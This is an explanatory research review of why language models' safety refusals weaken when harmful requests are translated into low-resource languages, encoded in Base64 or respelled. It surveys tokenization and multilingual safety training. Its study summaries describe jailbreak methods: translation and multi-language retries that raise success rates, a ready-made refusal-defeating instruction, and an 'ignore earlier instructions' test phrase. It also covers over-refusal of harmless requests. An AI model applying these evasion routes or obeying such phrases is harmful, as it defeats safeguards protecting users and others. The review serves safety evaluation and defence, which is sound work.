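# How translation, emoji and spacing weaken the safety training of language models

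## Safety training, language resources and tokens

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write dozens of languages. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime, mostly using examples in English. The models are often less likely to refuse the same request when it is written in a language with little text online, or in English with extra spaces, altered letters or emoji inside the words. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that three models that anyone can download refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of web text and 43.9% in languages with little.

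### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from web pages, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They don't choose the individual skills it learns. The model has to pick up some Swahili, Python and slang to predict Swahili news, Python code and forum posts. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text, but it has no settled habit of refusing requests.

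Safety training comes after pretraining. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests, have people or another model pick the best of several answers to each, and adjust the model towards the preferred answers, which are refusals for harmful requests and useful replies for harmless ones. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, and the text is far less varied.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that this imbalance, which they called mismatched generalisation, explains many failures. A model learns abilities in pretraining that safety training never covers. When a prompt relies on those abilities, the model still follows instructions but may not refuse harmful requests. Their main example was Base64, an encoding that rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "umbrella" becomes "dW1icmVsbGE=". Large models learn to read Base64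 because the web contains a lot of it, but their safety training probably included few or no examples in Base64.

The results fitted this account. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. The more capable GPT-4 could follow them, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones. Its greater ability had opened a safety gap that the weaker model did not have. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, later tried Base64 on a newer version of GPT-4, with a different set of requests, and it worked only 0.19% of the time. They suspected that OpenAI had added protection in the meantime. Developers can evidently repair a gap once they know about it, but nobody has a full list of what a model picked up in pretraining.

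The same pattern appears across languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that a model gets its multilingual ability from pretraining and that the later safety stage does not properly regulate that ability. Yong and colleagues describe their results with translated requests as mismatched generalisation.

This explanation remains a widely shared hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they confirmed it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a hypothesis that needs refinement, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it in much the same terms. Wei and colleagues also described a different failure, competing objectives, in which a request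 sets the model's helpfulness against its training to refuse, for instance through role play. Translation and odd spelling can work without creating that conflict.

### Resource tiers

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, even if it has many speakers. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 285 million native speakers.

They sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Aziz and colleagues use the same cut-offs for their 23 languages.

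| Resource tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples from Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | English, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hindi, Persian |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Yoruba |

A language's share of Common Crawl is only a rough stand-in for its share of a model's pretraining data, which researchers usually cannot check because developers seldom publish it. Common Crawl calculates the share from the main language of each web page, as identified by software that recognises 160 languages, so a page in two languages counts towards only one. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive leans towards English, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to send in web addresses. The share also does not measure the number of safety examples in a language, so two languages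 with equal shares may have had very different amounts of safety training.

Researchers differ in which languages they class as high-, medium- or low-resource. Yong and colleagues class Hindi and Arabic as high-resource and Bengali as medium, whereas Aziz and colleagues class Hindi and Arabic as medium. The low-resource languages are Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in Yong and colleagues' study, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in Deng and colleagues'. "Low-resource" results from these two studies therefore cover different languages, and comparing them requires first checking which languages each study included.

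### How text becomes tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. Most current tokenizers use some version of byte-pair encoding. This method repeatedly merges the most frequent pairs in a sample of text, so a string gets its own token only if it appears often enough (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025, *Broken-Token*).

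Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model. They start with the 256 values that a single byte (the basic unit of computer storage) can take; an unaccented English letter is one byte. They count every pair of neighbours in the sample, join the commonest pair into a new token, and count again with that token in place. This goes on until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, which is around 130,000 to 260,000 tokens in several current models. To process new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. With an invented but realistic list of merges, "umbrella" would go like this:

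| Merge | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | u · m · b · r · e · l · l · a | 8 |
| l + l | u · m · b · r · e · ll · a | 7 |
| e + ll | u · m · b · r · ell · a | 6 |
| u + m | um · b · r · ell · a | 5 |
| b + r | um · br · ell · a | 4 |
| ell + a | um · br · ella | 3 |
| br + ella | um · brella | 2 |
| um + brella | umbrella | 1 |

A tokenizer trained on text that rarely included "umbrella" might lack the last merge and stop at two tokens. A typo can also prevent merges. In "umbrrella", the extra r separates "br" from "ella", which blocks the last two merges and leaves four tokens: um · br · r · ella. A person barely notices the difference, but the model receives a different sequence of numbers, which can disrupt both its understanding of the text and its refusal of harmful requests.

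The effect is large when every word is unfamiliar. Zychlinski and Kainan took a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and replaced each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o split the original into 128 tokens and the altered version into 294.

### Scripts, emoji and the token premium

Outside plain English, a character usually takes more than one byte. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives each character a number called a code point, and the common UTF-8 format stores that number in one to four bytes. Accented Latin letters and Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew letters take two bytes. Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters take three, and most emoji take four. Unless the tokenizer has learned merges for the closed-umbrella emoji, for example, the model gets it as four separate tokens. Some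 emoji combine several code points. A waving hand with a chosen skin tone is a hand followed by a colour modifier, which takes eight bytes in all. Characters that look alike can also have different code points, as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" do.

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, traced how this adds up in Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" has a consonant and three attached marks, hence four code points and twelve bytes, and the tokenizer that GPT-4 then used made nine tokens of it. The English word is a single token. To compare whole languages they took the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages and calculated a ratio, the token premium:

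premium = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English original

Shan needed about 15 times as many tokens as English. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the differences between languages without removing them. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) made the same comparison on news sentences with tokenizers from current models. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English, and the median language needed roughly 1.7 to 2.15 times as many. The ratio for Hindi ranged from 1.34 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 to 4.56 with that of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the ratio for Khmer ranged from 2.43 to 14.32. Simplified Chinese needed slightly fewer tokens than English with one tokenizer.

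Much of the difference in how many tokens languages need comes from the sample of text that developers use to build the tokenizer. Serval trained small tokenizers on European Parliament proceedings and varied only the share of French. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Larger shares reduced the French token count only slightly and began to raise the English count.

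Even when tokenizers are trained on the same amount of text in each language, the number of tokens needed for the same content varies widely. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, after training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. One reason is that most tokenizers split text at spaces before they start merging, and some languages use many more spaces than others. The differences shrank when the researchers allowed merges across spaces, and also when they chose a vocabulary size to suit each language.

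The token premium shows how finely a tokenizer cuts a language's text, but the figures don't support using it to measure how poorly a model knows the language. Wolof, a West African language with very little text online, uses Latin letters and needs only 1.79 times as many tokens as English on Qwen3's tokenizer. Hindi, which has far more text, needs 4.56 times as many. Arnett and colleagues also note that the evidence is mixed on whether compact tokenization improves a model's performance. Whether a model refuses has to be tested separately.

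### Layers of protection

Companies that offer models to the public combine trained refusal with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes a combination of trained refusals, safety classifiers, and after-the-fact detection. These classifiers, also called guard models, are separate models that screen requests or answers for harmful content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a guard model flags something, the company can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

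AI companies can also monitor how an account behaves over time. Anthropic reviews patterns across conversations and can warn or ban a user. OpenAI makes its model refuse a wider range of requests about hacking from accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those decisions on appeal. That total covers every sort of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't show how many people were trying to get round a refusal by changing language.

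These layers can fail separately. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request that the main model can interpret. A guard model that handles Khmer poorly has the same problem. Account monitoring depends less on any one message, because someone who sends the same request in ten languages leaves a record of repeated attempts even if each message gets through. Test results depend heavily on which layers were present. Aziz and colleagues ran downloaded models and so measured the models' own refusal, while a test through a commercial service may also encounter filters. Anyone who runs a downloaded model privately can leave out the other layers.

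### Two situations and two kinds of error

When a model's refusals are weaker in a language such as Bengali, people who ordinarily write in it get less protection than English speakers. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm may receive harmful instructions without trying to get around the model's safety training. Other people change language or spelling on purpose, often with a translation service, because their English request failed. Deng and colleagues call these situations unintentional and intentional, although their intentional tests also included a ready-made instruction meant to defeat the model's refusal.

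A person who deliberately translates harmful requests into several languages can get more answers than someone who uses only one. Suppose a model answers 10 out of 100 harmful requests in each of five languages, and the ten are different each time. A person who uses one of these languages gets 10 answers, while a person who tries all five gets 50. Blocking all text in a poorly covered language would stop people from translating harmful requests into it, but it would also shut out everyone who speaks it.

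The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers use the term even when nobody is attacking the model. Definitions differ in detail. Yong and colleagues sort replies into those that engage with the request, refuse it or are unclear, and they count only the first group as successes. Wei and colleagues use similar labels and check only whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is accurate.

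A model can have a low rate of harmful answers without refusing often. In one low-resource language, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 29% of harmful requests and refused 5%. The remaining replies were unclear, and often GPT-4 had only identified the language or translated the request.

The opposite error is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. Aziz and colleagues therefore test both kinds of request in every language and subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero. In their low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, a difference of about 34 percentage points. Developers also track both errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe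 requests better than its predecessor and makes fewer needless refusals.

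## What tests with translated requests have found

In most tests of the language gap, researchers translate a list of harmful English requests, send the original and the translations to the same model, and count the harmful answers in each language. The best-known result is still from 2023, when 79% of requests got harmful answers. Most later tests have produced much lower numbers, partly because the 79% combines results from several languages.

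### The 79% figure

Yong and colleagues took the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench, a public list, and used Google Translate to put each one into twelve languages, four from each resource tier. They sent the translations to OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them. They added no role play and no instruction to ignore the rules. In English, GPT-4 engaged with 5 of the 520 requests, or about 1%.

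| Resource tier | Average rate for a single language | Combined rate for four languages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| Medium | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| Low | 35.2% | 79.0% |

The combined rate counts a request as a success if GPT-4 engages with it in at least one of the tier's four languages. In the low-resource tier, 411 of the 520 requests (79%) succeeded by this measure. The success rates for the individual languages ranged from 16% to 53%.

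If the same requests had got through every time, the combined rate would have been 53%. If success in one language had been unrelated to success in the others, it would have been about 84%, which comes from multiplying the four failure rates and subtracting the result from one:

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 0.84

The measured 79% is close to that, so GPT-4 was letting through largely different requests in each language. The 79% is therefore a fair estimate of how often a determined person with a translation service would succeed, while the 35% average is a better estimate for someone who simply writes in one of these languages.

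Later work often drops this distinction. In their review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) compare the 79% with a rate "below 15%" for high-resource languages, but the 79% is a combined rate and the 15% is an upper limit for single languages. The comparable pairs are 79% against 11% and 35% against 3%.

A reply counted as a success if it encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step that would help achieve it, so some successes were not dangerous. One that Yong and colleagues printed names a VPN as a tool for avoiding government censorship, which many people would call ordinary advice. They also found that GPT-4 gave less detailed answers to requests translated into low-resource languages than to English requests with a ready-made instruction added to defeat its refusal. Sometimes GPT-4 misunderstood the translation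 and took a computer "script" for the script of a play.

### Human translations in MultiJail

At about the same time, Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 15 requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages. OpenAI had chosen these requests because they were hard to refuse reliably. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave unsafe answers to about 11% of the requests in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

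Fifteen requests are too few to support strong conclusions, so the team assembled a larger set called MultiJail. It adds 300 opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful output from Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages, three per tier, and a second group of native speakers checked a sample. Including the English originals, the set contains 3,150 prompts.

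The team translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 label them as safe, unsafe or invalid. In the pilot with 15 requests, GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of human reviewers, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Unsafe answers in MultiJail | English | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
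| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues summarized this as roughly three times the risk in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In the same results, the risk in low-resource languages was almost eleven times the English rate for GPT-4 and almost 24 times for ChatGPT. These larger ratios are less certain because the English rates are based on only three unsafe answers from GPT-4 and two from ChatGPT. One more unsafe answer in English would have cut the GPT-4 ratio from eleven to eight.

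Deng and colleagues also counted the requests that GPT-4 answered unsafely in at least one language. These made up 22.9% of requests across the three low-resource languages and 27.3% across all the languages tested. When the team put a ready-made English instruction for defeating refusals before each request, GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28.3% in English and averaged 40.7% in the other languages. The differences between language tiers mostly disappeared. The team suspects that the instruction caused most of these unsafe answers, so the choice of language mattered less.

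Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but its average rate in low-resource languages was 35% in Yong and colleagues' study and 10% in Deng and colleagues'. Most of the gap is probably due to the choice of languages, because those in Yong and colleagues' low-resource tier have far less text than Bengali or Swahili. The two studies' results are close for the languages they share, even though they used different requests and one team translated with software while the other used people. Yong and colleagues found rates of 13.3% for Bengali and 2.7% for Chinese, and Deng and colleagues found 12.7% and 3.5%.

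### Widely spoken languages in XSafety

Refusal also weakened in languages with many speakers and a large presence on the web. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, which contains 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, including French, Spanish, German and Japanese. Most of the prompts came from a Chinese safety test. The team removed items tied to Chinese culture, ran the rest through Google Translate and had professional translators correct the results in two rounds.

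Across four models, an average of 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages. The gap varied widely by model. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 15.9% for ChatGPT, from 10.3% to 18.7% for Google's PaLM-2, and from 6.0% to 33.4% for Vicuna, an open model with little safety training of its own.

XSafety's "unsafe" label covers 14 kinds of problem, including insults, social bias, bad advice on mental health and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about physical safety. A model can fail many of these items without helping with a crime, which may be why its unsafe rate in English is much higher than in the other two studies.

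ChatGPT labelled most of the answers, using English translations, and human reviewers agreed with it in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. Errors at that rate could easily change the ranking of languages with close scores. GPT-4 is a stronger model but was not a better judge. Wang and colleagues had people review 100 answers on which the two models disagreed, and GPT-4 had wrongly marked 70 safe answers as unsafe.

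In the same study, asking ChatGPT to think in English first and then reply in the user's language cut its unsafe answers in languages other than English by 42%.

### Three tests from 2026

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a version of the experiment that takes about two hours on a laptop. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released for download in 2024, on 100 requests from HarmBench, another public list. The requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small guard model labelled the answers.

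Gaikwad excluded 25 requests for copyrighted text from the results. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write Yoruba well enough to do the same, so counting these requests would have made it look safer in Yoruba than in English. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages, with between five and eight in each language.

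Gaikwad calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 770 tries if the true rates were equal. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 375 prompts as unrelated when they are five translations of the same 75 requests. Poor translations and mistakes by the guard model could also account for some of the 35. For example, no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The direction of the result is believable, but the percentage could easily be off by several points.

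*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reported a much wider gap for four West African languages: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in the other languages. Each rate comes from only 14 requests, so a single answer changes it by about seven percentage points.

The gap is hard to interpret because the requests differed in framing as well as language. Faruna's English requests were blunt. Faruna wrote the other versions directly in their own languages instead of translating them, and gave the same aim a cultural setting such as a royal court, traditional medicine or a folk tale. Fictional and historical framings can weaken refusal in English too. Faruna reports that Gemini still refused most framed requests in English but gives no rate for them, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap came from the language and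 how much from the story.

The scoring leaned the same way. A program searched the replies for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counted very short replies as refusals. A longer refusal written entirely in Hausa would have counted as a harmful answer, as Faruna acknowledges. The benchmark's summary measure has a problem as well. Faruna defines it as the share of English refusals that disappears in the other language:

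loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For the lowest rate, 35% against 90%, this gives 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is simply 90% minus 35%.

The third and largest test, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), covered 12 models and 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. It reported "jailbreak" rates close to 100% when the models could reply freely, but those rates come from harmless tasks. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and added phrases typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to reply only in a fixed format. A model that went ahead with the task counted as jailbroken, although users would usually want it to do a harmless task.

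The more relevant result comes from a small part of the set, 60 plainly harmful requests with nothing added, five in each language. The share that models failed to refuse ranged from 12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 21% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, failed to refuse 18%, so specialising in the region had not made it noticeably safer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report no English results for the same requests, so IndicJR does not show how safety in these languages compares with safety in English.

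IndicJR also shows how much the format of a test can affect its results. In one version, the models had to begin their reply with one of three labels: refuse, comply or abstain. GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless requests in that version, but none when it could answer in its own words.

### Why the figures differ so much

The table compares the single-language results. For LSR and IndicJR, it counts as harmful every reply that the researchers did not classify as a refusal.

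| Test | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1% | 35% (four low-resource) |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1% | 10% (three low-resource) |
| Wang and colleagues | four models | 8% | 23% (nine widely spoken) |
| Gaikwad | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9% (five, mixed tiers) |
| Faruna | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 10% | 45% to 65% (four West African) |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 models | not reported | 12% to 21% (twelve South Asian) |

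The drop from 79% in 2023 to 9% in 2026 is no evidence of improvement, because the first figure is a combined rate, the second is an average over single languages, and the two studies had only Hindi and Bengali in common. In those two languages, GPT-4 engaged with an average of 9.9% of requests in 2023, and Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 10.0%. The models and the requests were different, so this doesn't prove that nothing improved. Gaikwad calls the lower figure consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training, but Meta released Llama-3.1 in July 2024, less than a year after Yong and colleagues ran their test.

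The results also depend heavily on what researchers count as a successful attack. Many replies in low-resource languages are unclear, so counting every reply that isn't a refusal gives a higher success rate than counting only harmful answers. This may be one reason why the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in 23 languages suggest a much larger problem than Gaikwad's 9%.

As with Base64, a more capable model may comply with requests that a weaker one could not follow. A low compliance rate in Yoruba can therefore occur either because the model refuses harmful requests or because its Yoruba is poor.

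In all five tests with an English baseline, the models were less safe outside English, whether people or software translated the requests. The six tests can't be used to measure how this gap has changed since 2023, because none of them applied the same requests, languages and scoring to both old and new models.

### What Anthropic reports by language

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. The card gives separate results for English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian.

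Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to between 97.5% and 98.1% of harmful requests in every language. English was near the bottom of that range, at 97.6%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in English (98.4%) than in any of the other six languages (99.2% to 99.7%). It also refused slightly more harmless requests in those six, up to 1.1% in Hindi compared with 0.4% in English. Opus 4.6 seems to have been slightly more cautious outside English with both kinds of request.

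These differences are far smaller than those researchers found in 2023. They are good evidence that a developer can nearly eliminate the gap for widely spoken languages, at least for direct requests in a single message. Anthropic ran its harder set of single-message requests only in English.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers the same seven languages but gives only combined figures, not one for each language. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and to 99.5% with them. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the 94.7% could mean no harmful responses in six languages and harmful responses to 37% of requests in the seventh. The April results make such a split unlikely, but readers can't rule it out from the September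 card.

Anthropic grades strictly, so the 94.7% also does not mean that the model is less safe than GPT-4 was in English in 2023. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic flagged details of this kind as failures even when the answer discouraged drug use.

None of the seven languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. The two cards therefore give no refusal rates for low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba and Hausa, the group in which outside researchers have found the widest gaps.

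Anthropic measures how well its models work in some of those languages. Its *Multilingual support* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, at 99.2% of its English score in both Bengali and Swahili. The model can evidently handle a request in Swahili almost as well as one in English, but these scores don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests as reliably.

Outside researchers have only partly filled this gap. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions. They also point to a kind of harm that translated lists of English requests are likely to miss. In a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse, a downloadable OpenAI model gave Hausa speakers answers that described toxic local products as safe for people. An ordinary question can lead to this failure, so a test that only counts refusals of harmful requests would not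 detect it.

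## How far English safety training carries over to other languages

Most published safety examples are in English, so whether a model refuses harmful requests in other languages depends largely on how well its English safety training carries over. It carries over well to languages the model handles fluently and poorly to languages it barely knows. Newer training methods have considerably narrowed the gap between languages in small models, although cruder methods can badly damage a model's other abilities.

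### What safety data contains

A typical safety example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used training method, raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a collection of more than 4,000 such examples in each of 12 European languages. The requests fall into 14 categories, including fraud, privacy violations, self-harm and weapons. Language models wrote the requests and the answers, and guard models checked the labels.

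Collections like this are unusual. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were entirely in English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap in safety research between English and other languages, including some with plenty of web text.

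That review counts publications rather than training examples, so it doesn't show what commercial developers use. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta did not disclose the languages of the safety data for the chat version of Llama 2. Preference data in general, which pairs a better answer with a worse one, still comes mostly from a few high-resource languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026).

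### Evidence that training carries over

Training for general answer quality does carry over between languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started with Aya 23, a model already pretrained and given basic instruction training in 23 languages. They gave it preference training on about 50,000 prompts, either all in English or spread over five languages, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the new answers with those of the original model.

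After English-only training, the new model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. After training in five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the 18 languages left out. Both training sets had the same number of prompts, so using more languages helped more than using more English prompts.

These results come from a method in which the model writes new answers during training and a second model, called a reward model, scores them. The gains in left-out languages were much smaller with DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers. The test used ordinary requests, so it shows that helpfulness carries over, but refusal may not.

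Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusal directly, using two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed most refusals. The models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers retrained each model on different parts of RefusEU and measured the attack success rate in all 12 languages.

| Training examples | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource |
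|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English only (2,889) | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| All twelve languages (34,668) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

In the larger model, English examples alone produced most of the reduction in successful attacks, but they left noticeable gaps, including a 19.8% attack success rate in Slovenian. Adding the other languages nearly closed these gaps. The twelve-language set is also 12 times as large as the English one, so the extra examples may account for part of this further improvement. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because a set of high-resource languages six times as large as the English one still left a success rate of 5.2%.

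The reverse seems true of the smaller model, which did better in the low-resource group after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages. However, it often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The test counts a refusal in English as safe, though such a refusal is of little use to someone who reads only Slovak. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest attack success rates of the released models in the study, never above 2%, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

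The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training in English carried over best. After training in Latvian, attacks succeeded 35% of the time in English and 33% in Polish, whereas after training in English they succeeded 6.2% of the time in Latvian. Training also carried over better between related languages. After training in Czech, the attack success rate was 3.9% in Polish and 6.1% in Slovak, but 18.8% in Latvian.

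Models that read images can also benefit from English-only safety training. *One Anchor for All* (2026) trained a small set of internal units in a Llama model that several languages share. This cut the model's average attack success rate across six languages from 24.0% to 5.9% in one setting and from 14.7% to 2.8% in another.

### Evidence that the gap opens during safety training

Shen and colleagues found much weaker transfer in an older, smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tested it in five high-resource languages and in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu, both before and after safety training. Their harmful rate is the share of replies that gave harmful answers, after excluding irrelevant replies.

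| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Trained on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Same, then trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model answered harmful requests almost as readily in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. Safety training reduced harmful answers in both groups, but much more in high-resource languages. A shortage of low-resource training examples can't fully explain this gap, because the researchers translated the same examples into every language. Safety training in a single low-resource language brought little or no improvement even in that language.

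The reward model had a similar weakness. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Training with its scores therefore can't teach a model much about refusing in a low-resource language such as Igbo.

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, which they say includes too little text in low-resource languages for later training to build on. To test this, they safety-trained a version of Llama 2 that had received extra pretraining on multilingual text. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% without the extra pretraining. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment adds little support for it, because the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points and the gap stayed the same.

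The European results look better partly because the languages are easier for the model. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish and Latvian as low-resource, yet both have far more web text than Igbo or Kamba. Their models had also learned to refuse once before, so retraining may have restored that behavior rather than taught it for the first time. Shen and colleagues used machine translation for both training and testing, and poor translations would weaken the effect of training.

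### When better understanding raises the risk

The harmful rate in Shen and colleagues' study can mislead readers about how much harmful text a model produces. Meta's chat version answered or refused 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these shares by the harmful rates suggests that about 32% of all its replies in high-resource languages were harmful, compared with 21% in low-resource ones. It refused less reliably in Hausa or Igbo but was also much less likely to understand the request.

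Three things have to happen before someone gets real help with a harmful request:

chance of a harmful, usable answer = chance of understanding × chance of not refusing × chance of a competent answer

The chance of not refusing applies only to requests that the model understands, and the chance of a competent answer applies only to those it understands and doesn't refuse. The table shows an example with three invented languages and invented numbers.

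| Illustrative language | Understands | Does not refuse | Answers competently | Harmful, usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvish, with plenty of text | 99% | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Borran, with a moderate amount | 85% | 40% | 70% | 23.8% |
| Cadrian, with very little | 20% | 90% | 15% | 2.7% |

The risk is highest in Borran, where the model understands most requests but refuses only 60% of the ones it understands. The model hardly ever refuses requests in Cadrian, but Cadrian looks nearly as safe as Alvish because the model can do so little with the language.

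If a new version understands 80% of requests in Cadrian, answers competently 65% of the time and refuses 30% of the requests it understands, up from 10%, the share of harmful, usable answers rises from 2.7% to 36.4% (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65). The model refuses more reliably than before, but it is more than ten times as risky in Cadrian because its understanding has improved faster than its refusals.

### How quickly models have learned Swahili and Yoruba

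Language models have quickly become better at understanding real low-resource languages. Anthropic has published its Claude models' scores in other languages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Model | Version of the test | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | older | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | older | 83.9% | 64.9% |
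| Claude Sonnet 4 | older | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | newer | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | newer | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | newer | 99.2% | 98.5% |

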